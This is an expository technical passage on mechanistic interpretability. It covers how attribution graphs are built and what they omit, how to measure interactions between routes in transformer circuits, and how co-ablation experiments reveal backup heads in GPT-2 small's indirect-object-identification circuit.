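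The corrupted prompt can also make a route look unimportant even when it changes that route. If two routes support the same answer and the corrupted prompt changes only one, the other still works as a backup. In GPT-2 small, for instance, a corrupted prompt that changed only the name signal from the S-inhibition heads would leave their stronger position signal intact. Using several corrupted prompts that each remove different information reduces this risk.

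### How an attribution graph is built

Attribution graphs need no corrupted prompt, because they divide the activity on a single prompt into contributions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built them at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in four steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using millions of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
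2. For one prompt, they replace the MLPs with these features and add a fixed error term wherever the imitation is inexact. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. This local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly.
3. They calculate the edge from feature s to feature t as aₛ · wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the combined weight of all direct paths to t, including those through the frozen attention. The edges into t add up to its total input.
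4. They prune weak nodes and edges.

An attribution graph can contain both branches of an OR gate. If two earlier features each contribute 3 to a feature that activates above 2, the graph includes both edges, each with a weight of 3. These weights show how much each feature contributed, not whether one could replace the other.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", there were two parallel routes. One led from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and the other led from the name to basketball. Suppressing either route had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other route. Both routes therefore contribute to the answer, and neither fully compensates for the loss of the other.

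### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph built with frozen attention doesn't show why a head attended to one word and not another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show why heads attended to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes many graphs essentially useless. On IOI, the S-inhibition heads act mainly by redirecting the name-movers' attention, so such a graph would omit most of the known circuit.

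Error terms interrupt other routes because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest one for Haiku had 21.7%. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

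The graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even though their inactivity can matter. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking for features active on either. The graph likewise omits any backup that stays inactive until something else fails. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would activate, which would target such backups directly.

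Pruning removes routes whose separate parts are weak. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the combined strength of all paths between any two nodes. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% increased the graph from 55 nodes to 236.

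The discarded nodes are individually weak but together hold about a fifth of the influence, enough for a route spread over many features. A fixed cutoff does not limit the total loss in this way. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes removing every edge whose size is below a constant ε. If ε is 0.01, a hundred edges of 0.009 into the same feature all disappear, although they add up to 0.9. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features from the start, partly to save memory. Diffuse routes are a realistic concern, since most of the positive response by backup heads in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was spread over 34 heads.

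### Testing the graphs by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether their graphs predict what happens in the original model. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph predicted was 0.72. They also made the same changes to the original model and its local replacement. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over subsequent layers.

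These results support the connections in the graphs but are weak evidence that no others exist. The ablations started from features already in the graph, and the researchers held attention patterns fixed, which prevented other heads from compensating by attending elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these conditions make the direct edges almost certain to be confirmed, so longer chains are the real test. They also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, not just to zero, before the output changed much. They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism incompletely, but parallel routes outside the graph could produce the same result.

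### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention patterns. A head's score for a pair of words, before softmax, is a product of the residual streams at the two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(vᵢ · Wuⱼ)

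Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activity and direction of a feature at the attending word, bⱼ and uⱼ are those of a feature at the attended word, and W combines the head's query and key weights. Bias and error terms account for the rest. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads responded both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side of these heads made the model stop copying "Sally" and predict generic names for an aunt.

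The extension also revealed parallel routes inside individual heads. When the aunt was called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", the heads that found "Sue" made two independent matches. One paired "Mary" with a feature for the word after "Mary", and the other paired aunt-and-uncle features at both positions. A graph with one node per head would not separate the two matches.

Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's attention heads to change its answer about Aunt Sally. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect a form of the Hydra effect, in which later heads begin attending to a word when earlier ones stop. The tests of the original graphs could not have detected this because they froze every attention pattern.

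Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to an edge, which can reveal many parallel paths behind a single connection. In an example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), it took more than forty heads to account for 80% of the attribution in the original model, but only five after further training to make attention sparse. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it describes the retrained model, and the extra training may have removed some of the original model's redundancy.

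Some omissions remain even with attention included. A head divides its attention among words, so a high score for one word matters only relative to the others, and researchers still have to look for important inhibition by hand. The extended method also replaces transcoder features with features of the residual stream at every layer. This avoids an exponential number of paths through successive heads, but effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt studied. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues showed that heads found the right option through "correct answer" features, but could not determine how the model had computed those features because error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

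## How to measure the interaction between routes

If components A and B contribute independently to the score, researchers usually expect ablating both to do as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. The interaction is the difference between the actual joint damage and that sum.

### Four runs for one pair

Measuring an interaction takes four runs: one with the network intact, one without A, one without B and one without either. Let Y(S) be the score after ablating the components in S, and let D(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S) be the damage, where Y(∅) is the intact network's score.

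| | B intact | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **A intact** | Y(∅) | Y(B) |
| **A ablated** | Y(A) | Y(A, B) |

The interaction is

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

In an OR gate with a score of 1, ablating either route alone does no damage and ablating both does 1 unit, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. In an AND gate, ablating either route or both does 1 unit of damage, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the joint damage equals the sum of the single damages, the interaction is zero. The interaction is also how much more damage ablating B does when A is already ablated than when A is intact, and the same holds with A and B swapped.

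Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured interactions between the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The score is the average logit of the endings above 41 minus the average logit of the endings up to 41. To ablate an MLP, they replaced its output with its average over prompts whose first year ended in 01. Ablating MLP1 alone did 0.374 of damage, ablating MLP2 alone did 0.517, and ablating both did 1.107:

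I(MLP1, MLP2) = 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216

Removing MLP2 worsens the result by 0.733 when MLP1 has also been removed, instead of 0.517. The measurement was repeated for every pair of the first four MLPs, and again with outputs from individual corrupted prompts in place of averages.

| Pair | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
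| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

Hanna and colleagues, who first described this circuit, presented the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A pure chain would give negative interactions, because ablating an early MLP already damages the input to later ones. Pairs that include MLP0 fit this pattern. But MLP2 partly compensates for the loss of either MLP1 or MLP3, which single ablations could not have revealed.

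An interaction is a net figure. MLP3 could both read from MLP1 and duplicate part of its work, and these two effects would have opposite signs and offset each other. The interaction of −0.039 between them is therefore only weak evidence that they are nearly independent.

The interaction also depends on the score used to measure damage. Suppose that a model chooses between two answers and that two routes each add 2 to the logit difference. Ablating either route lowers the logit difference by 2, and ablating both lowers it by 4, so the interaction is zero. The probability of the right answer falls from 98.2% to 88.1% after one ablation and to 50% after both, so by this score the interaction is 48.2 − 10.1 − 10.1 = 28 percentage points. The routes now appear to compensate for each other, although the network is the same.

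### Three or more routes

For larger sets, the interaction is whatever part of the joint damage the smaller sets do not explain. With three components, this means starting from the joint damage, subtracting the damage of each pair and adding back the damage of each single component:

I(A, B, C) = D(A, B, C) − D(A, B) − D(A, C) − D(B, C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

The general formula, called a Möbius transform, alternates signs in the same way:

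I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · D(R), summed over every subset R of T

For a single component, I(A) is D(A). Adding up the terms for every non-empty subset of a set S gives exactly the joint damage D(S), so the full collection of terms preserves all the information in the damage measurements.

Suppose that any one of three routes is enough for a score of 1. Ablating one route does no damage, because two remain. Ablating two does no damage either, because one remains. Every single effect is therefore zero, and so is every pairwise interaction, since each is 0 − 0 − 0. Only ablating all three brings the score down, which gives

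I(A, B, C) = 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1

If any one of three routes is enough to produce a behavior, someone who tests every component and every pair will conclude that none of the routes matters. More generally, when any one of k routes is enough, ablating fewer than k of them leaves the score unchanged, so revealing them takes k simultaneous ablations. The number of sets to test grows quickly with k. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million sets of four. In practice, backups are usually imperfect, so ablating smaller sets reveals some of the redundancy.

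The sign of a three-way term is harder to interpret than the sign of a two-way term. The table gives the terms for four arrangements of three routes.

| Arrangement | Damage from one, two and three ablations | Interaction of each pair | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one route is enough | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Any two routes are enough | 0, 1, 1 | +1 | −2 |
| All three routes are necessary | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | +1 |
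| Each route adds 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |

The three-way term is +1 both when any one route is enough and when all routes are necessary, so only the lower-order terms distinguish the two. Noising and denoising single components both miss the second arrangement, but testing pairs finds it.

Researchers who already know some of the routes can avoid searching every combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* contains a proof that the change in one component's damage, after a known set S has been removed, equals the sum of all the interactions that link the component to S:

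[D(S ∪ {u}) − D(S)] − D(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over every non-empty subset R of S

In the three-route example, let S = {A, B} and u = C. Once A and B are ablated, the damage from ablating C rises from 0 to 1. This increase equals I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C) = 0 + 0 + 1, so the comparison includes the three-way term without a separate calculation. However, positive and negative terms can cancel in the sum. The result also depends on the choice of S. If S contained only A, B would still work and C would still look irrelevant. The same paper reports that ablating the name-movers and backup heads of the IOI circuit together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

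MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest a check that takes even less compute, which is to ablate a whole group of similar heads and compare the damage with the sum of the damages from ablating each head alone. A difference proves that heads in the group interact, but does not show which ones. If there is no difference, either the heads do not interact or their interactions cancel. They also point out that leaving interactions unmeasured means assuming they are zero.

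### Noising, denoising and the bypass

Interactions affect experiments on a single component too, because the rest of the network is running at the same time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues study this with mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to separate the ways an exposure leads to an outcome. They define the bypass of any component M as everything else that enters the residual stream at the same point. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the stream arriving from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in its layer.

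M and its bypass now form a two-by-two table of their own. Each can carry its value from the original prompt or from the corrupted one:

| | Bypass original | Bypass corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **M original** | Y₁₁, the original run | Y₁₀, denoising M |
| **M corrupted** | Y₀₁, noising M | Y₀₀, the corrupted run |

Noising measures Y₁₁ − Y₀₁, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect, or NIE. Denoising measures Y₁₀ − Y₀₀, the pure indirect effect, or PIE. Both compare M's original value with its corrupted value, but noising does so while the bypass carries its original value and denoising does so while the bypass is corrupted. The difference between them is

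NIE − PIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀ = INT

and hence NIE = PIE + INT. Their INT has the opposite sign from the interaction defined above. If M and its bypass are the pair, then I(M, bypass) = −INT. When the bypass can cover for M, noising shows less than denoising, INT is negative and the interaction is positive. When M needs the bypass, noising shows more than denoising and the interaction is negative.

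Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, illustrate the two parts with diseases. High radiation exposure can damage the gonads, which causes infertility even after the exposure ends. This is a pure indirect effect, because the intermediate step is enough by itself. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. Here the intermediate step has an effect only while the original cause is present, so the effect is all interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele argue that the interaction part, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, can reveal how a disease works. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of interaction in neural networks.

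The names can be confusing because other authors use "natural indirect effect" for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins and then works with them to attack a disease. The activated proteins do nothing without the drug, so the natural indirect effect is zero as that paper defines it. But blocking the proteins in a patient who takes the drug would make it useless, so the natural indirect effect is large as Vaidyanathan and colleagues define it. The terms "noising" and "denoising" avoid this ambiguity.

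### The recanting witness

A researcher might try to remove the interaction by isolating the path through M. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when experiments can isolate an effect along chosen paths. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival too. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia would then need two values in the same patient, its value with AZT along the direct path to survival and its value without AZT along the path through antibiotics.

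Avin and colleagues call a variable R a recanting witness if a chosen path runs from the cause through R to the outcome, and an excluded path also runs from R to the outcome. The name reflects that R would have to take different values on the two paths. They proved that when there is a recanting witness, experiments on the variables cannot determine the effect along the chosen paths. Linear models are an exception, because the effects of separate paths add up.

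The residual stream acts as a recanting witness for almost every component. For example, the stream that reaches a head in layer 9 feeds the head and also bypasses it to reach every later layer. To isolate the path through the head, researchers must give the head the original stream while the bypass carries the corrupted one. A patient cannot both have pneumonia and not have it, but researchers can run a network twice and insert the head's output from the original run into the corrupted run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this method, called denoising, measures exactly the effect of the path through the component with the bypass blocked. Noising leaves the bypass at its original value, so its result also includes the interaction.

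They also derive how large the interaction can be. Let Ψ be the score as a function of the residual stream to which M writes, and let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in M's output and in the bypass between the two prompts. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, and |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖H‖

H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which describes how sharply the score curves. H̄ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs, and the maximum is over the same region. For example, suppose the score is the product of two coordinates of the stream. On the original prompt, M writes 2 to the first and the bypass writes 3 to the second. On the corrupted prompt, both write 0. Noising M lowers the score from 6 to 0, denoising M leaves it at 0, and INT is 2 · 1 · 3 = 6.

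The interaction disappears if the prompts do not change M, if they do not change the bypass, or if later layers respond to the two changes additively. Some interaction is hard to avoid because attention, normalisation and the MLPs make the response nonlinear. Prompts that differ less tend to produce less interaction, but are not always better. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted IOI prompts by swapping tokens for similar ones instead of using three unrelated names, the interactions nearly vanished and noising and denoising ranked the heads almost alike. But noising then left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with the three-name prompts.

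### Interactions in the IOI circuit

With the three-name prompts, the two tests give very different results for the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs. The table shows the interaction, I(M, bypass), for ten heads from the IOI circuit. A positive value means that the bypass compensates for the head.

| Head | Class | Denoising effect | Rank | Noising effect | Rank | Interaction with bypass |
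|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | +2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | +1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name-mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 | +0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup name-mover | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 | +0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup name-mover | 0.076 | 12 | −0.024 | 128 | +0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | −1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | −1.062 |
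| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 | −0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | −0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | −0.365 |

Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting it in the original run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. In the notation of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 0.294 = 2.575 + (−2.281). Corrupting head 9.6, the second-strongest name-mover, raises the logit difference, so ranking heads by noising alone would place it 142nd of 144. Ranking by noising also lowers the four backup heads that resemble name-movers, from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128.

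Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26 (the circuit has 26 heads), but denoising leaves out all of them except head 5.5. These heads help turn attention away from the repeated name, and the corrupted prompt contains neither a repeated name nor the names "Mary" and "John". Even if a restored head redirected the name-movers' attention, they would presumably have only "Alice" or "Bob" to copy, which would not favor "Mary" over "John". Combining the two rankings would help, but both could still miss a head, as in the arrangement where any two of three routes are enough.

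The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Which components interact

The interaction with the bypass shows that something else affects how much a head matters, but not what. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in pairs and groups. For any set C of components, the Möbius formula gives

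D(C) = Σ D(M) + Σ I(T)

where the first sum covers each component M in C and the second covers every subset T with at least two components. Each single damage D(M) is a noising effect, so it can be split again into PIE and INT:

D(C) = Σ PIE(M) + Σ INT(M) + Σ I(T)

The damage from ablating several components together includes interactions among those components as well as interactions between each component and its bypass. These two kinds of interaction can support quite different conclusions about the same head.

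The backup name-movers are the clearest case. The four that resemble name-movers all have a positive interaction with their bypass, as a backup should. Yet three of them gain almost nothing when the three name-movers are removed as a group, so it seems unlikely that the name-movers were compensating for them. The interaction with the group is −0.015 for head 10.10, +0.017 for head 10.1 and +0.009 for head 9.0. The fourth, head 10.6, gains a modest 0.097.

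The heads that respond more strongly do not resemble name-movers in the intact network. Ablating head 10.2 lowers the score by 0.05 in the intact network and by 0.31 once the name-movers are removed. Head 11.2 normally favours "John", so ablating it raises the score by 0.36, but ablating it without the name-movers lowers the score by 0.24. These results suggest that several heads in the class contribute in both conditions instead of becoming more important after damage. Wang and colleagues did not select the class by growth in influence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect on the final score, so a head's direct contribution could still grow while later heads offset the gain.

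The heads earlier in the circuit behave like a chain. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503. If an induction head has failed, the S-inhibition heads have less to pass on, so losing one of them has a smaller effect.

A positive interaction suggests that two heads cover for each other only if both help with the task, so researchers have to read it together with the damage from ablating each head alone. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name-mover have positive interactions, yet these heads do different jobs. For example, ablating the negative name-mover 10.7 alone improves the score by 1.25, but ablating it after the S-inhibition head 8.6 improves the score by only 0.62. The interaction is +0.63 because head 10.7 does less harm when S-inhibition is weaker.

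Whole groups can interact strongly as well. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The smaller ablation did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. With the circuit intact, ablating the other 118 heads did 1.44 of damage, so

I(circuit, other heads) = 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 ≈ −2.52

allowing for rounding. The other heads help while the circuit works, but once it has gone they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them improves the score by 1.08. When every head carries values from a prompt without "Mary" or "John", the model has almost no basis for choosing between them, so a score near zero is what one would expect. Ablating only the circuit leaves the other heads reading the real prompt, and they evidently favour "John".

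The usual faithfulness gap, here 1.44, is a noising effect, so it includes the interaction between the outside heads and the circuit. It therefore does not measure what the outside heads would contribute by themselves.

IOI is an unusually favourable test because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into classes by other methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that an interaction may mix several relationships and be hard to interpret when a job is spread over many components. They see interaction values as a way to guide a search over combinations, not to replace it.

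### Redundancy and synergy

Published interaction scores are easy to misread because the sign that means redundancy in one paper can mean synergy in another. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) calls two features redundant if either can substitute for the other, and synergistic if they achieve more together than separately. It starts with features missing and measures what each one adds, so its synergy is a negative interaction in the convention used here, and its redundancy is a positive one.

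*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, almost reverses the labels used here. It subtracts the sum of the single effects from the joint effect, as in I(A, B), but calls the result synergy and interprets negative values as redundancy. In the model AlphaMed-8B, ablating attention heads and selected MLP neurons together did less damage than the sum of the separate ablations, with a difference of −1.806, or 24% of that sum. The paper calls this redundancy between heads and neurons. Under the definitions used here, a negative value suggests that the components work in series or that the score had little further to fall. The paper cautions that this is a single, unreplicated measurement.

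| Source | Quantity | Two routes that cover for each other | Two routes that work in series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention used here | I(A, B) | Positive | Negative |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | xINT, between components | Positive | Negative |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | INT, with the bypass | Negative | Positive |
| Aghilar and colleagues | Signed difference | Negative ("redundancy") | Positive ("synergy") |
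| *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* | Joint minus expected effect | Positive ("coupling") | Negative ("redundancy") |

"Redundancy" can reasonably describe the components, when each is enough on its own, or the damage, when the second ablation mostly repeats what the first has done. Readers therefore need the formula as well as the label. The sign that indicates redundancy can also change with the number of components. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) measures the information that attention heads share, and interprets both positive values for pairs and negative values for triples as redundancy.

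### What one score per pair can hide

Even with the signs translated, a single number for each pair can mislead. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for a three-way XOR, whose output is 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. They replace any missing input with random values and average the output. If any input is missing, the average is ½, because the remaining inputs give no information about the answer. The output is 0 or 1 only when all three are present.

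The output value is ½ when all inputs are missing and stays at ½ when any one or two are added back, so every pair term is ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0. The whole effect is in the three-way term, which is +½ when the output is 1 and −½ when it is 0. Scores that keep interactions of each order separate, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, therefore assign zero to every pair.

Another common score, the Shapley interaction index, averages a pair's interaction over different sets of other inputs. For two inputs of the three-input XOR, the interaction is zero when the third input is missing and ±½ when it is present, so the index is ±¼. A researcher who took positive values as synergy and negative values as redundancy would call the same two inputs synergistic on some examples and redundant on others, even though the mechanism is the same.

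The result also depends on where the experiment starts. If the output is 1 and a researcher starts with all three inputs present, removing any one lowers the average to ½, and removing more leaves it there. Ablating any single input now has an effect, and every pair has an interaction of −½, as in an AND gate. When the output is 0, the same removals raise the average to ½ and all the signs reverse. All these effects would cancel in an average over equal numbers of both kinds of example.

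Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single score with three numbers for each feature. They add the feature to every combination of the other features and measure the gain, which is the reduction in the model's error. Uniqueness is the smallest gain. Redundancy is the gain when the feature is added alone, minus the smallest gain. Synergy is the largest gain minus the gain when the feature is added alone. Adding an XOR input reduces the error only when the other two are present, and then by ½, so its uniqueness, redundancy and synergy are (0, 0, ½). If any one of three inputs were enough for a gain of 1, adding an input would produce a gain of 1 when it was alone and 0 when another was present, so the three numbers would be (0, 1, 0).

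These profiles distinguish cases that a pair score does not, but they do not identify which partners a feature interacts with. The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns networks like the XOR, in which all the interaction is third-order or higher, and Aghilar and colleagues state that it is not a general impossibility result. The complete set of Möbius terms would describe the XOR exactly, but computing it requires a run for every combination of components, and n components have 2ⁿ combinations. Aghilar and colleagues could test all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

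## Experiments that intervene on several routes at once

Components can be combined in too many ways to test them all, so every practical experiment tests only a small selection. The selection that takes the least work starts from a route researchers already know.

### Removing a known route first

Wang and colleagues found the backup name-movers by ablating the name-movers and then searching again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a general scan. Given a known set S of heads, the researchers take three steps:

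1. They ablate each remaining head alone and record how the logits change.
2. They ablate all of S together.
3. With S still missing, they ablate each remaining head again and record the further change.

A head's score is the growth in its effect:

growth = E(change with S missing) − E(change with S present)

E measures the size of a change across the whole vocabulary. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of word i and pᵢ is the intact model's probability for that word, then

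E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Likely words count most, and adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change. The score doesn't require a right answer. Because it squares the changes, however, a head that opposes the right answer more strongly after the damage can also score highly.

A toy model in the same paper shows why the second scan is necessary. The answer's logit is q + (1 − q)b. The known route supplies q, which is 1 when the route is intact and 0 when it is ablated. A backup supplies b, which is 1. While q is 1, the factor 1 − q is 0, so ablating the backup changes nothing and its gradient is zero. A component with no connection to the output would give the same results. Once q is 0, ablating the backup lowers the logit from 1 to 0, while ablating the unconnected component still changes nothing. No score based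 only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network can distinguish the backup from the unconnected component.

The researchers tested the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with the three name-movers as S. They ranked the other 141 heads and used ROC-AUC to measure how highly the eight backup name-movers ranked. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, and a random ranking gives 0.5. Ranking by growth gave 0.941. The best of the usual scores from the intact network, the layer-blocking version of attribution patching, gave 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the ablation, without subtracting their effect before it, gave 0.758, because some heads have large effects in both conditions.

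Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads. Dividing the later effect by the earlier one, instead of subtracting, raised the ROC-AUC to 0.984 and placed all eight backups in the top 20. Some observations of the intact network also worked well. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" gave 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity follows that of the name-movers gave 0.93. The proof doesn't rule out either method, since both use information beyond a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect. But ranking by attention to "Mary" requires already knowing what a name-mover does.

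To test whether the result depended on which heads were removed, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40, so doing similar damage by removing other heads did not reveal the backups.

The scan finds heads that matter more after the ablation, whether or not their outputs change, so the researchers also ran a freezing test like that of Gupta and colleagues. With the name-movers ablated, holding the eight known backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads whose importance grew most lowered it by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads, whose results varied widely. The selected heads were therefore actively compensating.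 But a large drop does not by itself identify a backup name-mover. Freezing eight heads chosen by the gradient method lowered the logit difference by 1.36, although none of them were known backups. One possible reason is that they included copy-suppressing heads, which could not relax their suppression while frozen.

The heads' direct contributions also suggest that the known backups are only part of the response. When the name-movers stopped contributing their 2.52 to the logit difference, the backups' total contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the total for all the other heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. LayerNorm rescaling does not explain most of the backups' growth. With every LayerNorm's scaling factor fixed at its original value, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average for the other heads became negative and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

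The backups also responded gradually. As the researchers reduced the name-movers' outputs in four equal steps, the average length of the backups' output vectors grew to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its original value. These nearly equal increases agree with the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found and show no sign of a sudden change.

Ablating the groups together shows how much redundancy single ablations hide:

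| Ablated heads | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the damages are roughly additive. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint damage.

The main limitation is that the scan requires a known route to start from, which researchers must find some other way, such as by measuring direct effects on the logits. Part of a route can be enough, since removing a single name-mover gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94. But adding four unrelated heads to the three name-movers reduced the ROC-AUC to 0.74, and starting from the induction heads gave 0.36. To look for further backups, researchers can add the heads they find to S and scan again, reusing the measurements from the intact network.

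Conditional removal has a clear advantage in the well-studied circuit that contains the backup name-movers, but its advantage elsewhere is uncertain. In eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, growth correlated positively with the repair measured by freezing, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, removing four induction heads together with the ten heads that showed the most growth did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads. However, ten heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did more damage than the ten chosen by growth in three of the eight models, and ten chosen by the gradient method did slightly more damage on average.

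### Testing every combination of a small set

When researchers have only a few candidate components, they can test every combination of removals, called a full factorial design. The simplest model is the double knockout in genetics. Yeast cells can often survive the loss of either of two genes but die without both, which geneticists call synthetic lethality. Comparing the normal cell, the two single knockouts and the double knockout reveals a backup that neither single knockout would show.

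Aghilar and colleagues applied a full factorial design to ten heads of the IOI circuit: the three name-movers, the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate-token head 3.0 and previous-token head 4.11. They ran all 1,024 combinations of intact and mean-ablated heads on 30 prompts and repeated this with five samples of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on a single CPU.

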